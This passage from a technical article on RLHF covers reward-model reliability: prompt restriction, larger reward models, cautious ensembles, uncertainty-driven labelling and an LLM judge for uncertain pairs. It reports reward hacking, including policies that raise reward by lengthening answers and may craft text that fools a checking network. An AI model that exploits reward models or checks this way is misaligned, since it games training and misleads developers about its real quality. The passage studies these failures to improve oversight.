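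All these responses came from an untrained policy, and selecting among them moved the distribution at most about 5.2 nats from that policy. Reinforcement learning would be a harder test, because the policy could learn to exploit the small network as well as the reward model by writing text with a high score and a low prediction error.

### Familiar prompts and larger reward models

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA avoided unfamiliar prompts and used a better reward model. They found that prompts unlike the reward model's training data often made RLHF unstable or caused it to collapse, so they took RLHF prompts only from the 82,000 preference pairs that had trained the reward model.

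They also left out mathematics and competitive programming, where later training stages could check answers automatically. In an early experiment, keeping the mathematics prompts in RLHF had lowered the score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, by 2 percent. Restricting prompts this way limits prompt shift, but the policy's responses to familiar prompts can still become unlike those in the reward model's training data.

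To address that problem, they used larger reward models. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The largest reward model gave the best ArenaHard results after correcting for length and formatting. Training against the smallest tended to raise the reward by making answers longer, while answer length stayed much more stable with the largest. The largest also gave about 3 percent higher accuracy on AIME 2025 than the smallest.

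Changing how the loss averages over tokens and limiting extreme rewards extended stable training with the small reward model from 350 to 950 steps, but did not make that model equivalent to a large one. The corrected ArenaHard score rose from 43.1 to 46.6 after the first change, then fell to 45.8 after the second.

The large reward model could still be wrong even when training was stable. After RLHF, the 8-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without extended reasoning scored 20.7 points lower on IFEval, which checks whether responses obey precise instructions. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the reward model favouring qualities that people like but that conflict with strict instructions. They corrected the problem in the next stage using automatic checks.

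### What caution costs

Caution also blocks new outputs that are better than the old ones. Suppose the policy produces a new kind of reply with a true value of 4, and three reward models score it 1, 4 and 7. The mean equals the true value, but the worst-case score and the variance-penalised score (with λ = 0.5) are both 1. Both cautious methods therefore rank the new reply below a familiar one that all three models score 2.5.

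In iterated RLHF, a policy that misses an improvement in one round can keep missing it in later rounds. The policy seldom writes the new kind of reply, so labellers seldom see it, and the next set of reward models gets little data that would make them agree about it. A few labelled comparisons might have resolved the disagreement. Coste and colleagues asked whether ensembles would still bring similar gains when developers retrain the reward models on fresh labels. Wolf and colleagues combined reward models from different rounds, but this doesn't answer the question because those models were trained on different data.

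One way to reduce the conflict is to avoid outputs the reward model is uncertain about when training the policy, but seek them out when choosing what to label. Asghari and colleagues apply the second part of this idea. They use disagreement within their ensemble to choose which pair goes to the simulated labeller, and train the policy with a separate point estimate of the reward. They also collect comparisons from a more varied version of the policy than the one they evaluate. It samples each token from the five most likely, while the evaluated version always takes the most likely one. Unusual responses can then get labels without appearing in the final output.

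Labelling every uncertain pair would waste effort because some compare two responses that the policy should avoid anyway. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) argues for labelling the pairs whose uncertainty matters most for improving the policy.

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tests a related idea during policy training. Its reward model reads both responses at once and predicts the difference in reward, which avoids the undetermined constant. The model also estimates how far its internal features for the pair are from those for its 6,766 training pairs. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the large reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 compares the two responses, and its verdict replaces the reward model's prediction.

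On RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models can ignore style, accuracy was 68.0 percent without the judge. Sending the judge the most uncertain 44 percent of pairs raised accuracy to 81.9 percent, while sending it the same number of randomly chosen pairs raised accuracy to 77.1 percent. The distance therefore helped find pairs that the reward model was likely to get wrong.

The gains from policy training were much smaller. The trained policy's ArenaHard win rate was 28.1 percent without the judge, 29.8 percent when the judge received the most uncertain 18 percent of pairs, and 28.5 percent when the judge received a similar number of pairs chosen at random. Selecting by uncertainty beat random selection at all three thresholds, but by only 1.2 to 2.4 points.

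Xu and colleagues suggest having people judge the most uncertain pairs and adding newly labelled pairs to the reward model's training data, but they tested neither idea. People could not answer quickly enough to guide each policy update, but they could label the pairs between rounds. That workload is manageable, because the 18 percent came to 21,363 pairs, about as many as Anthropic collected from its RLHF policies in 2022.

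Developers who rely on uncertainty alone would still miss errors the reward model makes confidently, such as the preference for lists that most models in an ensemble shared. They could catch some of these by also labelling a random sample of the policy's outputs. If 2 percent of outputs contain an error, a random sample of 150 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one such output, however confident the reward model is.
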